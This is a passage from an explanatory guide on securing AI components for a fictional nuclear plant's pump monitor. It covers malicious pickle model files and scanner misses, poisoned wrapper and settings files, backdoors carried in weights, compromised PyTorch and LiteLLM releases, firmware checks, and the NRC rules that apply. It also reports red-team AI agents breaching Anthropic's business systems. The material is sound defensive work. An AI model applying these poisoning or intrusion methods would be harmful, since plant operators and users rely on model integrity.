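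The choice between the network and a formula depends on how much more accurate the network is, and a vendor's headline figure isn't enough to show this. A model that diagnoses 99 per cent of faults in a plant simulator has learned to recognise simulated faults, which may look cleaner than real ones. Plants also have few real failures to test with. If a network caught 19 of 20 recorded bearing faults and a formula caught 17, the difference could easily be luck. The plant should ask for both models' results on the same real pumps, including false alarms per year and how early each warning came.

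The fictional plant accepts the deep network for the advisory monitor because the plant's conventional alarms and inspections don't depend on the network's weights. It also asks the vendor to supply a simple formula for each main bearing and to show what the network detects that the formulas miss. For the version that adjusts pump speed, the plant would insist on a model its engineers can read, even if it was somewhat less accurate.

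## Checking model files, software, chips and cloud services

A computer has to open the pump monitor's model file before anyone can test the model. With some file formats, opening the file can run a hidden program, so the plant has to check the file first. It also has to check what the model depends on, from the settings stored beside it to the chips it runs on.

### Model files that can run code

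A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, but loading it also requires information about how to arrange them. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a storage format called pickle that saves instructions for rebuilding the model along with the weights. A computer that opens a pickle file follows these instructions, which can run almost any function available on that computer, including one that deletes files or sends passwords to a stranger. This happens during loading, before the model has processed any pump readings, and the weights may still be sound.

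Developers have known about this weakness for years and still use the format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories (project folders) created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of the repositories, or 9.3 per cent. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM had published some of them. Hugging Face's scanner had results for 8,859 of the files and rated 5,840 safe, 2,998 worth caution and 21 unsafe. The researchers counted all 21 "unsafe" files as harmless in their later tests, so the survey shows how common the weakness is but does not measure how often anyone exploits it.

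Security researchers found two models on Hugging Face containing malicious code that the site had not flagged as unsafe. According to heise's *Hugging Face*, the site's pickle scanner apparently failed to recognise the file as a pickle, and two other scanners found no problem. The model the researchers examined looked like a trial of the method. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that the pickle scanner looks for functions on a blacklist, so it can miss a dangerous function that nobody has listed yet. *SafePickle* (2026) cites a finding that 95 per cent of the malicious models observed on the site use pickle.

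Scanners also raise false alarms. The one Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. Their own scanner works out what a file would do when opened, without carrying out the risky steps, then checks whether each step makes sense for that kind of model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their collection and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of 959 harmless ones. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 tests, the scanner could still miss up to about 3 per cent of attacks like those in the collection. An attacker who had studied the scanner might evade it more often.

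A plant can avoid most of this trouble by refusing pickle files. Formats such as safetensors and GGUF hold only numbers and descriptions in a fixed layout, so they contain no instructions for the computer to run. The program that reads them could still have a bug, but that is a much smaller risk. A less strict option is a restricted loader, which opens pickle files but blocks any function that isn't on an approved list. One such loader, PickleBall, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models in its evaluation. The study that introduced it, *PickleBall* (2025), also reports that people who convert a model to safetensors often keep the old pickle file beside the new one, so the plant should delete any leftover copy in case a program opens it by default.

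Converting a model to a safe file format does not remove a backdoor from its weights, because conversion copies the backdoor too. Nor can conversion undo harm done before it. The fictional vendor downloaded its pretrained model as a pickle file. If that file was malicious, its code ran when the vendor loaded it, perhaps on the same computer that held the plant's five years of readings.

The plant asks where the vendor opened the model file. The vendor should have used a disposable computer with no network connection, passwords or customer data, and exported only the weights. Isolation limits what code hidden in the file can reach, but that code could still alter the weights during the export. The vendor can make this harder by repeating the export with a different tool on another machine and comparing the two sets of weights.

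### Wrappers, templates and settings

A model comes with wrapper code that prepares its inputs and formats its outputs, templates that supply standard wording for language models, and settings files that hold the values the software uses. Many organisations verify the weights carefully but treat these supporting text files as unimportant.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered only the wrapper and settings files of 15 language and image-reading models, leaving the weights untouched. The two altered files together changed the final output, and an inspector who read only one of them would have had trouble noticing. In the five models of the main test, the change appeared in 91 to 100 per cent of outputs, and in 68 to 82 per cent after the researchers applied various scanners and filters. The attack also mostly worked when the weights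 and software packages were signed but the wrapper and settings were not. Signing the complete bundle blocked it, since any later edit to any file would have invalidated the signature.

The changes in this experiment were harmless, such as an added banner, and the models handled text and pictures. The pump monitor has similar files, though. Suppose it puts each reading on a common scale before passing it to the model:

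z = (x − m) / s

The formula z = (x − m)/s measures how far a reading x is from the normal value m, relative to the normal spread s. The settings file supplies m and s. For a bearing that usually runs at 60 degrees with a spread of 5, a reading of 75 gives z = 3, which is clearly abnormal. If somebody changed m to 70, the same reading would give z = 1, and the model would treat the bearing as only slightly warm. Tests of the weights would not detect the change, because m is stored in the settings file.

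This problem is among the easiest to check for, because a settings file is short and an engineer can read it. The plant compares it line by line with the previous version and asks the vendor to justify each difference. The wrapper code is longer, but reviewers can examine it like any other software.

Even the complete bundle leaves out some components. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that controlled image generators' output by tampering with the software that supplies their random numbers, while the model file stayed identical to the official release.

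### Libraries

Most AI software relies on libraries that its developers download from public repositories. The main repository for Python is the Python Package Index (PyPI). Developers build and run neural networks with PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI libraries.

In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name as one of PyTorch's own components. The standard installer gave the PyPI version priority, so people who installed PyTorch's nightly test release on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package. It collected files from the user's computer, including login keys for other machines, and sent them to an outside server. PyTorch replaced the component with one under a new name and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Users of the stable release were unaffected, which is a good reason to keep test releases out of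 a plant.

More recently, attackers have tampered with real packages that many people already use. They have done this twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models. In March, attackers obtained a publishing token (a kind of password) through a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner, and used it to upload malicious releases. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of these releases in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before the store quarantined them. According to Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026), the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

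The pump monitor doesn't call language models, so it shouldn't contain LiteLLM, and the AI bill of materials should confirm that it doesn't. But the vendor's programmers may well use LiteLLM in their work. Malware in LiteLLM that stole their passwords could give an attacker access to the monitor's code without appearing in the bill of materials.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. Its main advice is to use a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every library so that the installer refuses anything else. It also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release. Either precaution would have protected users during those two and a half hours in March.

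Waiting three days before installing new releases would not have been enough in 2022, when the false PyTorch component went unnoticed for about five days. A plant that updates its monitor twice a year can easily require every library to be at least 30 days old, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. However, a waiting period works only if other people install the release first and notice the problem, so the rule is sensible for libraries with millions of users but does little for the vendor's own code, which perhaps a dozen plants run.

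### What a signature proves

In 2013 and 2014, a hacking group called Dragonfly broke into the websites of industrial control software vendors and bundled malware with the vendors' updates, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Nuclear Power Plants Have a 'Blind Spot' for Hackers* (2018). Customers could receive malware even when they downloaded the right file from the vendor's own website. Hashes, signatures and build records each address part of this problem.

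A matching hash shows that the plant has the file the vendor hashed, but only if the hash arrives by a separate route from the file. An intruder who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash posted next to it.

A digital signature removes the need for a separate message each time. The vendor keeps a private key secret and gives customers the matching public key. Its software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. The plant needs to obtain the public key safely only once, perhaps in person. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but that person might have stolen the key. Stuxnet's makers signed part of their malware with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, and Windows accepted it.

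A build attestation is a signed record of how a file was built. The service that builds the software records the version of the source code it used, the instructions it followed and the hash of the result. The customer can then trace the file to its source instead of just to a company. In March, the attackers used a stolen token to upload their releases directly. According to PyPI, attestations let users notice when a release has bypassed its usual process. LiteLLM has since adopted the publishing method that supports them.

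In October 2026, attackers used LiteLLM's official release process to attack it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file containing an administrator's key, which the company accidentally published in May. Staff deleted the file about three hours later, but nobody revoked the key.

On 10 October an attacker used it to get into an internal system and found a token that gave full control over the company's code repositories. The attacker then changed the release process so that it could build from a doctored copy of the code, stored under the name Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. But in the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had the tokens to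 pose as two people.

On 21 October LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Anyone who checked the signature would have found it valid. A build record that named the source might have revealed the switch, but only to a reader who noticed a hyphen. Simpler precautions worked better. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's notice, the malicious release on PyPI reached only people who installed LiteLLM without specifying an exact version, and customers of the company's private enterprise registry were not affected.

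Build records are weaker still for trained models. A second team can often rebuild ordinary software from its source code and get an identical file. Training rarely repeats exactly, partly because rounding depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Processors that share the work may add in a different order each time, and the differences grow over millions of training steps. A second team would get a model that behaves similarly but has a different hash, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering.

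The pump monitor could arrive with a matching hash, a valid signature and an accurate build record listing the training files and their hashes, even if one of those files contained poisoned pump records. The paperwork is still useful because it rules out tampering after signing and lets investigators identify which other plants received the same file. To determine whether the model is safe to rely on, the plant also has to test the model and check its data.

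### Chips and firmware

A server contains many pieces of firmware, any of which can contain a hidden weakness. In 2013 the security researcher Billy Rios bought an explosives detector online, took it apart and found a technician's password permanently built into it. He presented the finding at a conference the following year. According to the Pulitzer Center article, an employee of a US nuclear facility phoned a few days later to ask for more details, and Rios learned that nuclear facilities also used the device. The password was probably meant as a convenience for technicians, not as sabotage, but an intruder could have used it too.

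When the pump monitor's server arrives, plant staff can compare serial numbers with the maker's shipping records and look for signs that someone has opened the case. They can often read out the firmware and compare its hash with the one the maker publishes, or reinstall it from a copy obtained directly from the maker. Many servers also record a hash of each piece of firmware as they start, which helps reveal later changes. However, these records depend on a chip in the same server, and a tampered chip could report whatever hash the plant expected.

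The plant has to take the processors largely on trust, because a modern AI processor has tens of billions of transistors and examining them destroys the chip. The plant can at least run the same 500 sets of readings through the model on its server and on a computer with another maker's chips. The outputs should agree apart from tiny rounding differences. A chip built to misbehave only on a rare input would still pass, for the same reason a backdoored model would.

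This gap is probably acceptable for an advisory monitor. By Eggers's reasoning about early suppliers, a saboteur targeting one plant would do better to tamper with the server in transit. The plant therefore gains more from checking the firmware and the shipping than from trying to check transistors.

Some plants already assume that a trusted supplier can deliver a flawed product. Nebraska Public Power District, which runs the Cooper nuclear plant, tests all the equipment it receives for vulnerabilities, even from vendors it trusts. In 2017, its staff spent three days auditing a supplier of critical digital equipment and learned that the supplier was retesting parts from its own suppliers. They also found a written security control whose effective date was the date of the audit.

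### Cloud services and hosting on site

The cloud company that rented computers to the pump monitor's vendor has already handled the plant's readings and the finished weights. An intruder with the vendor's password could reach them without entering the cloud company's buildings, however well guarded those are. Martin reports that the attacker who published the malicious LiteLLM release in October was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud within about four and a half hours. The plant can ask the vendor who had access to its account, whether they needed a physical security key to log in, and when the vendor deleted the plant's data. It usually has to take the answers, and the cloud company's internal security, on trust.

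If the vendor offered to run the monitor in the cloud as well, the plant would lose several of its own checks.

| | Plant's own server | Vendor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in use | Staff can check the file's hash at any time | The plant relies on the vendor's word |
| Updates | Nothing changes until staff install it | The vendor can change the model overnight |
| Live readings | Stay on site | Go to another company's computers, perhaps abroad |
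| Chips and firmware | Staff can inspect the server, but not the inside of its chips | Staff can inspect nothing |
| Lost internet connection | The monitor keeps working | The monitor stops |
| Upkeep | The plant guards and repairs the server itself | The cloud company does most of the work |

The cloud does better in the last row, since a large cloud company may well fix flaws faster than a plant with two people who understand the server. CISA and its partners add in their guidance on AI in OT that foreign suppliers may have to obey directions from their own governments, and that cloud connections can delay data. A short delay hardly matters for a monitor whose alerts people act on over hours or days, but losing control over the model matters more. A plant using the cloud version could send it the same 500 sets of old readings every week and compare the outputs. A difference would show that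 something had changed, but the test would miss a change that affected only other readings.

Hosting on site is harder when the AI is built into control equipment. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work, and a buyer may not know that a replacement flow meter contains software. The IAEA has warned that a product's manual may not make this clear, according to the Pulitzer Center article. CISA and its partners suggest asking where any model the device uses is hosted, whether the device can run on site without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and under what conditions the operator can switch off the AI features.

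The plant shouldn't rely on the answers alone. Technicians can put the device on a test bench, disconnect it from the internet and check that it still does its basic job. They can then connect it to an isolated network that records every attempt to contact the outside. They should repeat both tests after each firmware update, because an update could turn a disabled feature back on. If a controller can't do its basic job without a distant server, the plant should buy a different one.

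### Suppliers have suppliers too

AI developers also depend on other companies' software. In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had run for less than 12 hours before entering the business systems of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The agents got in through flaws in outside software that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Cathedral said they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026).

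Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed limited internal information, but said users' conversations, source code and model weights were not compromised. It said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had blocked the access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. It also said Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications of its findings, Crónica Viva reports.

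Cathedral sells security and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so both had reasons to slant their accounts. Neither account suggests that anyone could have altered a model. But an intruder can learn from messages and meeting notes who approves releases and which systems those people use, and a smaller AI company might have noticed the intrusion later or not at all. The fictional plant has no contract with the developer of its pretrained model or with that developer's software suppliers, so it can't audit them and checks what it receives instead.

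### Receiving the pump monitor

The plant receives the monitor as a server and a portable drive. Staff follow these steps in order. If any step fails, the delivery stops until somebody has explained the failure.

1. Quarantine. Staff log who delivered the server and the drive, check the seals and lock both in a room with no connection to any plant network. They use a receiving computer that has never been connected to one either.
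2. Compare the delivery with the parts list. An extra file is as good a reason to stop as a missing one.
3. Check the hashes and signatures of the complete bundle, including the wrapper and settings, with a public key that the vendor handed over in person. If this check fails, staff return the drive without opening the files.
4. Read the build record. Staff confirm the exact name of the source repository and compare the hash of the training history with the one they calculated when they exported it.
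5. Check the formats and libraries. The plant accepts the model only in a format that holds no instructions. A file of 20 million weights at four bytes each should take up about 80 megabytes, so a much larger one needs explaining. Staff reject any library less than 30 days old, unless it fixes an urgent flaw, and search for the others in lists of known vulnerabilities and malicious releases.
6. Inspect the server. Staff check the serial numbers and install fresh firmware from the server maker.
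7. Run the monitor on the isolated server for two weeks with recorded readings. The test network logs every attempt to make an outside connection, and there should be none. Technicians also set the clock forward six months, in case hidden code is waiting for a date.
8. Review the settings. A pump engineer reads every line, or every changed line in an update, and approves each alert margin, sensor assignment and normal value.
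9. Test the model. Staff compare its outputs on two makers' chips, then run the secret reference set and the recorded history with simulated wear.
10. Release. Two people who did not run the tests review the results and sign for the exact hashes that passed. An integrator installs the files using the plant's laptop instead of their own, and staff check the hashes again on the installed server. They keep the previous version, if there is one, so that they can go back to it.

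The two people at the last step must use separate accounts, each tied to a physical key, and nobody may waive that rule to meet a deadline. The six-monthly updates go through the same procedure, except that staff only need to confirm that the server's firmware hasn't changed. An urgent security fix can skip the two-week run if the plant's conventional pump alarms are working, but staff still check its signature and read its settings.

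## Contracts, quality rules and regulators

Several of the receiving checks need something only the vendor can supply, such as its public key, its build record or an explanation for a changed setting. If the contract doesn't require the vendor to provide them, the plant has to ask for them as a favour, and it has much less bargaining power once it has signed.

### Seven contract terms

A vendor may offer to warrant that its model contains no backdoor. The warranty would give the plant a legal claim if one were found, but the vendor can't know that the warranty is true and the plant can't test it. The fictional plant prefers contract terms that let its own staff carry out checks. Several of these terms are based on questions that CISA and its partners recommend asking, rewritten as obligations. The plant chose the time limits itself.

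| Term | What the vendor agrees to do | Check it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Identify every AI feature and the model it came from, and give 90 days' notice before changing either | Staff compare the answer with the parts list, and plan a full retest if the base model changes |
| Bill of materials | Supply a new one with each update | Staff compare versions and search for components with known flaws |
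| Notice of flaws | Report any flaw, suspected tampering or exposed key within 72 hours, including at its own suppliers | Staff disconnect the monitor or repeat the relevant tests |
| Limits on plant data | Use the readings only for this plant's model and delete them on an agreed date | Staff inspect the access and deletion records |
| Offline operation | Make every function work without an outside connection | Technicians unplug the network cable and repeat the acceptance tests |
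| Right to disable AI | Keep the basic functions and the warranty in force if the plant switches the AI off | Technicians switch it off on a test bench, and again after each update |
| Audit access | Open the training records, settings and build system to the plant or an agreed third party | Auditors trace the delivered model back to the files that went into it |

A notice clause that covered only "vulnerabilities in the product" would not have obliged LiteLLM to tell its customers about the administrator's key it accidentally published, because nothing in the product had changed. The fictional plant's clause also covers exposed keys. The 72 hours begin when the vendor first suspects a problem, because a vendor can take months to confirm one.

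The limits on plant data are the hardest to enforce. A deletion record shows that the vendor deleted one copy, but the plant can't search the vendor's other computers or products. Any weights the vendor trained on the data also still reflect it after deletion. The contract therefore has to specify whether the vendor may reuse those weights for other customers, because a clause about "data" alone might not cover this.

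Audit access helps with two of the gaps in the parts list: the fine-tuning settings and the names of the operators who supplied pump records. The vendor may refuse to show these to a customer but agree to show them to an outside assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The assessor can then tell the plant whether the records match the delivered model without passing on the details.

A contract with the vendor doesn't bind the developer of the pretrained model, so the vendor can't promise that the developer will report a flaw. The vendor can promise to watch the developer's announcements and pass on anything relevant, which is weaker but still useful. The plant also reserves the right to refuse an update and keep receiving support for the old version for a year. Otherwise, staff who found something odd in an update would have to choose between installing it and losing support.

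### Nuclear quality assurance

US plants can't decide for themselves how much evidence to demand for safety-related equipment, which has to work for the reactor to shut down, stay cool and contain its radioactive material in an accident. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations sets quality assurance requirements for this equipment. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, added the appendix in 1970, according to *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule the NRC proposed in July 2026. Reactors were becoming more complex, and incidents and near misses had shown that plants needed a formal way to catch errors in design and construction.

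Of the 18 criteria in Appendix B, the most important for a purchaser require the plant to put its technical and quality requirements into the purchase documents, check the supplier and the delivered item, test against written acceptance limits and keep the records. The plant must also control design changes as strictly as the original design. Each six-monthly retraining of a safety-related model would presumably count as a design change, even if the vendor called it routine maintenance.

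A related rule, Part 21, requires suppliers of safety-related components to report serious defects to the NRC.

The pump monitor falls outside both rules. Main feedwater pumps generally aren't safety-related, because separate emergency pumps can supply the steam generators if the main pumps fail, and the monitor only advises people. The vendor therefore has no duty under Part 21 to report a defect in the monitor. The notice clause in the contract may be the only thing that obliges the vendor to tell the plant.

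### Dedicating a commercial model

Few AI companies run a quality programme that meets Appendix B, and most would have little reason to start one for such a small market. A plant that wants to use their products for safety-related work could try commercial-grade dedication. The NRC describes this as an acceptance process to provide reasonable assurance that a commercial item will perform its intended safety function. The plant may then treat the item as equivalent to one made under an Appendix B programme.

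The plant, or a specialist company acting for it, first identifies the item's critical characteristics, the properties it needs to do its job. For a bolt, these might be the dimensions, hardness and alloy. Each characteristic is then verified by inspection, test or analysis. To rely on the vendor's own quality controls for a characteristic, the plant can survey them at the vendor's premises (NRC, *Commercial Grade Dedication*, 2009). NRC inspectors use the procedure *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs* to check that the dedication programme satisfies Appendix B.

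The pump monitor would need this treatment only if the plant gave it a more important job. Suppose the plant also used it to monitor the emergency pumps, and counted its results towards the periodic tests that the NRC requires for them. This is plausible, since Idaho National Laboratory (2025) has described for the NRC how AI-aided monitoring might help plants meet testing requirements for safety-related equipment. The table lists some possible critical characteristics, with limits that the fictional plant might set.

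| Characteristic and limit | How to verify it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the approved hashes for the model, wrapper and settings | Calculate the hashes on the installed server | How the approved files behave |
| Speed: a result within 10 seconds of each reading | Time it with all 200 channels running | Very little |
| Repeatability: the same estimate for the same readings, to within 0.1 degrees | Replay 500 sets of readings | Readings outside those 500 sets |
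| Input limits: no estimate if a reading is outside the range in the training data | Feed in readings just inside and outside each limit | Unfamiliar combinations of ordinary readings |
| Failure: a clear warning if a sensor or the server stops | Unplug them one at a time | Failures that nobody thought to try |
| False alarms: no more than six a year | Replay the five-year history | Performance on new data, since the vendor trained on this history |
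| Detection: at least 95 per cent of worn bearings | Run it on recorded faults | A great deal, because there are so few recorded faults |
| No hidden behaviour | No test can verify this | Almost everything |

The first five are ordinary engineering, and a good technician could verify them in a week or two. The limit on detection looks just as precise, but it is much harder to verify. The calculation is the same as for the 3,000 tests, with n as the number of worn bearings that the monitor must detect in a row to give 95 per cent confidence:

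0.95ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 58.4

The plant would therefore need records of 59 worn bearings that the vendor hadn't used in training, and the monitor would have to detect every one. If the plant had only 20 and the monitor caught them all, it could claim a detection rate of at least 86 per cent. The plant could make up the shortfall with simulated faults, but would then have to justify the simulator as well.

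Copies of a model file with the same hash are identical, so tests of one copy apply to all of them on equivalent computers. This is an advantage over parts such as bolts, for which a plant tests a sample and assumes that the rest are similar. However, an updated model is a new item, and the old version's test results can't be assumed to apply to it.

Dedication of digital equipment has always required more than testing. Guidance from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the NRC accepted in 1997, adds "dependability" to the physical and performance characteristics of digital devices. Because testers can't measure dependability directly, they look at how the maker designed the device, controlled changes and dealt with past faults. For a model, the equivalent evidence would be the training records, the data's provenance and the vendor's handling of earlier versions. The vendor of the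 pump monitor could supply much of this for its fine-tuning but almost none for the pretrained model. The plant would currently struggle to justify dedicating this network for safety-related work, though it might be able to justify dedicating a small formula trained on its own readings.

### Is the monitor a critical digital asset?

Even equipment that isn't safety-related may come under the cyber security rule, 10 CFR 73.54. The rule requires plants to protect digital systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness functions from cyberattacks up to the "design basis threat", the strongest attack that the NRC expects them to withstand. The NRC (2026) explains in a proposed revision of its security rules that 73.54 is performance-based, so plants may choose how to achieve this protection. Most follow approved guidance, either the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 or an industry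 equivalent, NEI 08-09.

The rule also covers supporting equipment whose compromise would harm one of the protected functions. In 2010 the NRC decided that the rule covers equipment on the electricity-generating side of a plant that could cause an unplanned reactor shutdown. The feedwater pump controller is therefore very likely a critical digital asset, and the version of the monitor that adjusts pump speed would be one too.

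The advisory version is harder to classify because its status depends on how the plant installs and uses it. It performs none of the protected functions itself. But if data can flow from the monitor's server back through the historian to the pump controls, an intruder could use the server to reach those controls, and the plant would have to treat the monitor as a critical digital asset. The same would be true if technicians recalibrated shared sensors based only on the monitor's output, or if operators relied on it in place of a required inspection. The fictional plant blocks the return path and requires a reference instrument for every recalibration. It therefore concludes that the monitor is not a critical digital asset, and records these conditions with the conclusion.

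A plant should be suspicious of its own reasoning when it concludes that a system isn't a critical asset, because that conclusion saves a lot of work. Regulatory Guide 5.71 includes purchasing controls for critical assets, such as trusted delivery routes, tamper-evident seals and security testing by both the developer and the plant. None of these are required for other systems. The fictional plant applies them to the monitor anyway, since they largely duplicate what it already does on receipt.

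A change in how the plant uses the monitor also requires repeating the assessment. If a maintenance manager cancels an inspection round because the monitor has been reliable, the monitor may have become a critical asset even though its software hasn't changed.

### What regulators have found so far

None of these rules was written for trained models, and the NRC has spent several years working out how well they fit. In 2024 the Southwest Research Institute completed an assessment for the agency on where AI might fall outside existing rules and guidance. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, reports that the institute identified potential gaps in 71 regulatory guides and sorted them into eight categories. One is "implied manual actions", which covers guidance written on the assumption that a person will do something an AI system might do instead. Others include special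 computations, software for critical applications, testing before start-up that may leave out AI, and periodic testing and monitoring, which is closest to the pump monitor.

The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and the testing of predictions. It also recommended reviewing other federal agencies' work and running a pilot on AI that the industry is likely to use. It found that existing AI standards from professional societies did not readily fill the gaps. The recommended guidance has no separate category for supply-chain tampering, although guidance on data quality would partly cover it.

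An NRC working group then considered nine ways to respond. It favoured several kinds of guidance, from an informal desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide covering AI in general. Its least preferred options were revising the 71 guides one by one, relying on outside AI standards, making no changes and writing new regulations. The group recommended that each area of the agency choose the form that suits it, beginning with the uses that will arrive first. Dennis gives online monitoring as an example.

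This sensibly avoids writing detailed rules for technology that may be out of date within a year, but in the meantime a plant has no agreed list of evidence to collect. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, applicants and reviewers struggle to judge whether an application is complete, and recommends talking to the NRC before applying. The NRC had done some of the groundwork about two decades earlier, when it reviewed methods of checking sensors while a plant is running, including neural networks.

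The US, UK and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications in 2024. They advise developers to build on established nuclear engineering practice and to consider both how much harm a failure could cause and how much the AI can do without a person. Based on these two factors, the two versions of the pump monitor would need quite different evidence even if their models were identical. The principles are not binding and don't specify how much evidence is enough.

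In a more practical exercise, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's International Regulatory Laboratory (RegLab) brought together regulators, plant operators and technologists to work through an imaginary AI system that detects anomalies in live plant data. They prepared a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, then examined it over two workshops. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) summarises the resulting report.

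The participants saw benefits in earlier warnings and lower costs. They also wanted independent verification of the data, a way to trace and audit it, and tight limits to stop the AI from operating outside the conditions in its training data. They were most cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. For such uses, they called for diverse and redundant barriers and suggested using fixed rules or physics models to corroborate the AI's output. They concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the safety consequences are greater.

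RegLab's conclusions are informed opinions about a system that nobody built, so they can't show that any of these measures would catch a tampered model. They are better evidence of what a regulator is likely to ask. A plant operator who can show traced data, enforced input limits and an independent check will have answered some of the regulator's first questions.

The NRC has also run a tabletop study, in which experts work through a hypothetical system on paper. According to the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*, researchers from Argonne and Sandia national laboratories and the NRC presented a preliminary safety analysis of condition monitoring with machine learning in September 2025. The working group expected a research letter from the project to set out ways of evaluating various uses. NRC staff also completed *Investigation of Machine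 Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) that month, a study of recirculation pumps in boiling water reactors. Some NRC staff have therefore worked on something very like the fictional monitor.

In May 2026 the NRC sought a contractor to list how plants use AI or plan to, and to compare the resulting cyber risks with Regulatory Guide 5.71, its cyber security guide. The contractor will also draft a framework for assessing AI systems, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants*. The NRC set a ceiling of $250,000, which might pay for a small team for several months. It acknowledged in the solicitation that AI may require new cyber security guidance, so a plant that fully follows the current guide can't assume it has covered the risks particular to AI.

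### Proposed changes to the US rules

The NRC is revising Regulatory Guide 5.71, which it asked the contractor to use. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the agency to overhaul its regulations and reduce unnecessary burdens. In June 2026 the NRC proposed new security rules, along with an update to the guide that would remove about 19 per cent of its controls and let plants take credit for good cyber security practices that aren't in it.

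The agency says it wants to concentrate on safety and security instead of general cyber hygiene. This is reasonable because a plant with thousands of critical digital assets can spend a lot of time documenting controls that make little difference. But the percentage of controls cut doesn't show whether the cuts matter. The purchasing controls are among the most useful for AI systems, and a plant should check whether they remain in the final guide before it drops any of its own.

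The proposal would also end separate notifications of cyber security events. The NRC says no plant has ever made one, because plants have used the general procedures for safety and security events. They would continue to do so under the proposal, with the procedure depending on the function affected. The present rule also covers events that could have affected a function but didn't. If a plant found a backdoor in a model during acceptance tests, no function would have been affected, so it isn't clear that the general procedures would require a report, even though other plants with the same model would want to know.

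New applicants could choose between 73.54 and a newer rule, 73.110, which grades cyber security requirements by the consequences of an attack. Another change would let plants audit their contractors' and vendors' staff-screening programmes every 24 months instead of every 12. The NRC would still require these audits more often than audits of plants' own programmes, because plants can observe contractors less easily. The 24-month interval would apply to the fictional plant's integrator if its staff, who install the monitor, needed unescorted access to the site.

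The NRC's *Cybersecurity Enhancements* describes a move from cyber security inspections every two years to every three. The pump monitor would then receive six updates between inspections instead of four. The move comes with new guidance on choosing which critical digital assets to inspect, based on risk and consequence. In April 2026 the commission also approved plans to carry out security inspections with about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026).

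NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's announcement of the security proposal that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies (NRC, 2026). The agency estimates that the whole package, most of which does not concern computers, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on how it discounts future savings.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group that has long campaigned on nuclear security, takes a much more negative view of the proposed changes. In its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argues that their clear purpose is to save reactor owners money. He objects above all to letting plants replace their armed guards with local police, and to accepting attacks that could release more radiation than the Three Mile Island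 accident did. He also criticises the closure of the NRC office that handled security and incident response.

These criticisms concern guards and physical attacks, so they aren't evidence against the cyber security changes, which leave the basic duty to protect critical systems in place. The more specific worry about AI is that the NRC may settle on a shorter list of controls before anyone has worked out which ones AI systems need.

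The separate proposal on quality assurance would add an alternative to Appendix B, called Appendix T. Commenters had told the NRC that Appendix B was inflexible, unfamiliar to many suppliers outside the nuclear industry and inconsistent with international standards. They also said it doesn't explicitly address digital systems or software. The NRC based Appendix T on ISO 19443, an international quality standard for nuclear suppliers. Appendix T would require stricter quality checks for items that are more important to safety, and would add requirements for software throughout its life.

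Operating plants such as the fictional one would gain little from this, because the option is for new applications. An applicant would have to build a copy of a reactor that has already been built and operated, without changing the equipment's design, classification or manufacturing methods. The NRC might then no longer need to oversee the suppliers. It reasons that it would already have verified the equipment and manufacturing methods at the first plant.

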